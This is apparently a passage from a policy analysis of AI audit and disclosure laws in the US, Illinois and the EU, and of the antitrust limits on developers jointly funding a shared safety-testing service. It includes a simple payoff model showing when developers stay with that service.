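Most current disclosure proposals concern developers' models and research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues sort this information by who should provide it and who should see it. They want companies to publish voluntarily what they know about the science of AI progress and how far they have automated their own research. They would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents that describe how a model should behave. Some especially sensitive details would go only to the government.

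The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, also separates public from confidential reports. According to Fist and colleagues, developers would have to publish a safety framework, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that a Senate proposal would put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, in charge of enforcing disclosure by certain AI companies.

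Confidential reporting could help when a shared evaluator has caused an accident. If clients first learn of the accident from the press, each has to guess how bad the fault is and how the others will react. If a regulator hears first, it can check whether the evaluator has fixed the fault, and the public announcement can include what it found. But a regulator that wants to keep the evaluator in operation may delay the announcement too long, leaving clients exposed to a fault they don't know about. A fixed deadline for publication would limit the delay.

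### Duties that replace expectations

If the law required all five developers to pay for the testing service, each would know that the others were staying. But real laws usually require only some kind of outside audit and let the developer choose the auditor.

Illinois is due to require annual third-party audits of large AI developers from 2028. The bill senators introduced in May 2026 covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year and hire a third party to audit them, with protections for trade secrets, according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. The bill also prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers and false statements about catastrophic risk.

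An audit duty guarantees demand for auditors in general, which does not necessarily keep a shared service alive. Suppose the law requires every developer to buy outside tests, and another auditor sells tests of the same value, 25, for a price of *x*. A developer that leaves the shared service gets 25 − *x*. One that stays gets 15 if the service survives. If the service closes, it has lost its fee and must still pay the other auditor, so it gets 15 − *x*. With *p* as the chance that enough others stay, staying is worth it when

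15*p* + (15 − *x*)(1 − *p*) ≥ 25 − *x*, that is, when *p* ≥ 10/*x*.

| Price of the other auditor | Belief threshold for staying |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.25 |

Without the law, the threshold was 0.6. If the alternative costs 25 or more, the duty keeps the five developers in the shared service when their belief is 0.4. If they can satisfy the law by paying an auditor 15, the shared service becomes more fragile than it was without the law. This assumes that the auditor's tests are as good as the shared service's. A lenient auditor whose tests are worth less could still attract developers that care mainly about complying.

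The effect of an audit law therefore depends on who qualifies as an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would create an official in the Commerce Department who could license independent assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Licensing could exclude auditors that companies choose mainly for their leniency. It could also worsen the shortage of evaluators, at least at first, if few qualified.

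The European Union relies more on public powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

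An expert appointed by the Commission doesn't need the developer's goodwill to get access, so the fear of losing a client has less influence on the report. But the Commission can evaluate a model only under certain conditions, such as when the provider's own information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. This power is meant for cases where ordinary cooperation fails, and it doesn't give any evaluator a steady income.

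Duties under American federal law remain uncertain. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a proposal to require developers to take reasonable precautions and to let the commerce secretary send in government auditors, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. President Trump suggested that existing law was enough.

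The Democrats have since won majorities in both houses. Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audit and disclosure duties for research in which AI systems help build their successors.

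People may not prepare for a legal duty that might never take effect, just as they may not rely on a guarantee they doubt. An evaluator deciding in 2026 whether to train auditors for Illinois has to guess whether the law will still apply in 2028. If the evaluator expects Congress to override the law, it may not hire auditors, and the resulting shortage could become an argument for delaying it.

Existing law might give voluntary promises some force in the meantime. The White House accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but the FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company told customers that outsiders audited its models and then quietly ended the audits, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive. The threat of FTC action would work like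 a penalty for leaving, but only for promises specific enough to prove false, and it could also lead companies to promise less.

### Antitrust limits on agreements between developers

Some of these remedies require agreements between competitors. The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal without further inquiry. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

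An agreement to slow down AI development could count as a limit on output, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, and no safety argument would then be likely to justify it legally. The firm says a court would see an agreement very differently if companies invested in safety research together but set their own development timetables. It also says embedded evaluators don't require competitors to coordinate at all.

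This reasoning leaves most of the remedies available to the testing service. An evaluator can offer each developer a refund separately, and a foundation can hold a reserve or guarantee compensation, without any agreement between developers. A joint fund, or a contract that binds each developer only if three others sign, does involve such an agreement, but a court would probably apply the rule of reason because the agreement is to buy tests. The legal risk would rise sharply if the members also agreed to hold back any model until the shared evaluator had approved it.

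A shared service can also harm outsiders. If the five largest developers committed to one evaluator, competing evaluators might lose their market, and a small developer might not be able to afford the fee. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define a joint project narrowly, limit the exchange of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and consider whom the project might exclude. Terms that are firm enough to prevent a run may therefore also make the commitment look more exclusionary.

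Companies disagree about how much extra protection they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible if joint safety work is already legal but a joint slowdown is not.

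A much narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the Banks–Schiff proposal had become part of that bill. Congress was still negotiating the final text at the start of December. The proposal would help developers warn each other about a faulty test environment, but it would not cover an agreement to fund an evaluator or to slow down.

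Enforcers are wary of going further. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said the requests sounded like "moat digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The objection is strongest against joint control over release dates. It applies less to a shared testing service open to newcomers at a fair price, which would be unlikely to keep them out.

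Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One argued that courts applying the rule of reason may be unable to weigh a safety benefit against a loss of competition, because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers in that case had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous work, and the Court rejected the defence. Developers may therefore need to show that a shared evaluator improves competition, for example by letting customers compare products, and not only that it makes AI safer.

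The forms of protection on offer differ in strength:

- A statutory exemption removes liability for whatever conduct Congress describes.
- A safe harbour protects arrangements that meet stated conditions, and its strength depends on whether Congress or an agency creates it.
- Agency guidance explains how officials intend to enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, but private parties and states can still sue.
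- A business review letter gives the Justice Department's view of one proposed arrangement.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers limited antitrust protection. Companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint venture face a rule-of-reason inquiry and, if they lose, pay actual damages instead of triple. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for an agreement on pace. A joint venture to develop safety tests looks like a much better fit.

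Competitors currently have no general guidance on collaboration. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One submission proposed protecting research collaborations with a market share below 25 percent. If that means the members' combined share, the proposal would not help the companies that matter most here. If five developers had equal shares, for example, any two of them would together have 40 percent.

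A 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Justice Department may be a better model. It said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. According to Mondaq, this approach could extend to model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but not necessarily to capabilities or release dates. In September, the Justice Department was considering updating the guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said he would meet any leading AI company that had a concern, but that none had asked.

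For a shared testing service, a business review letter looks like the easiest way to reduce legal doubt. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A letter would not stop private lawsuits. But the Justice Department publishes these letters, so a favourable one would reassure all the developers at once, and each would know the others had read it.
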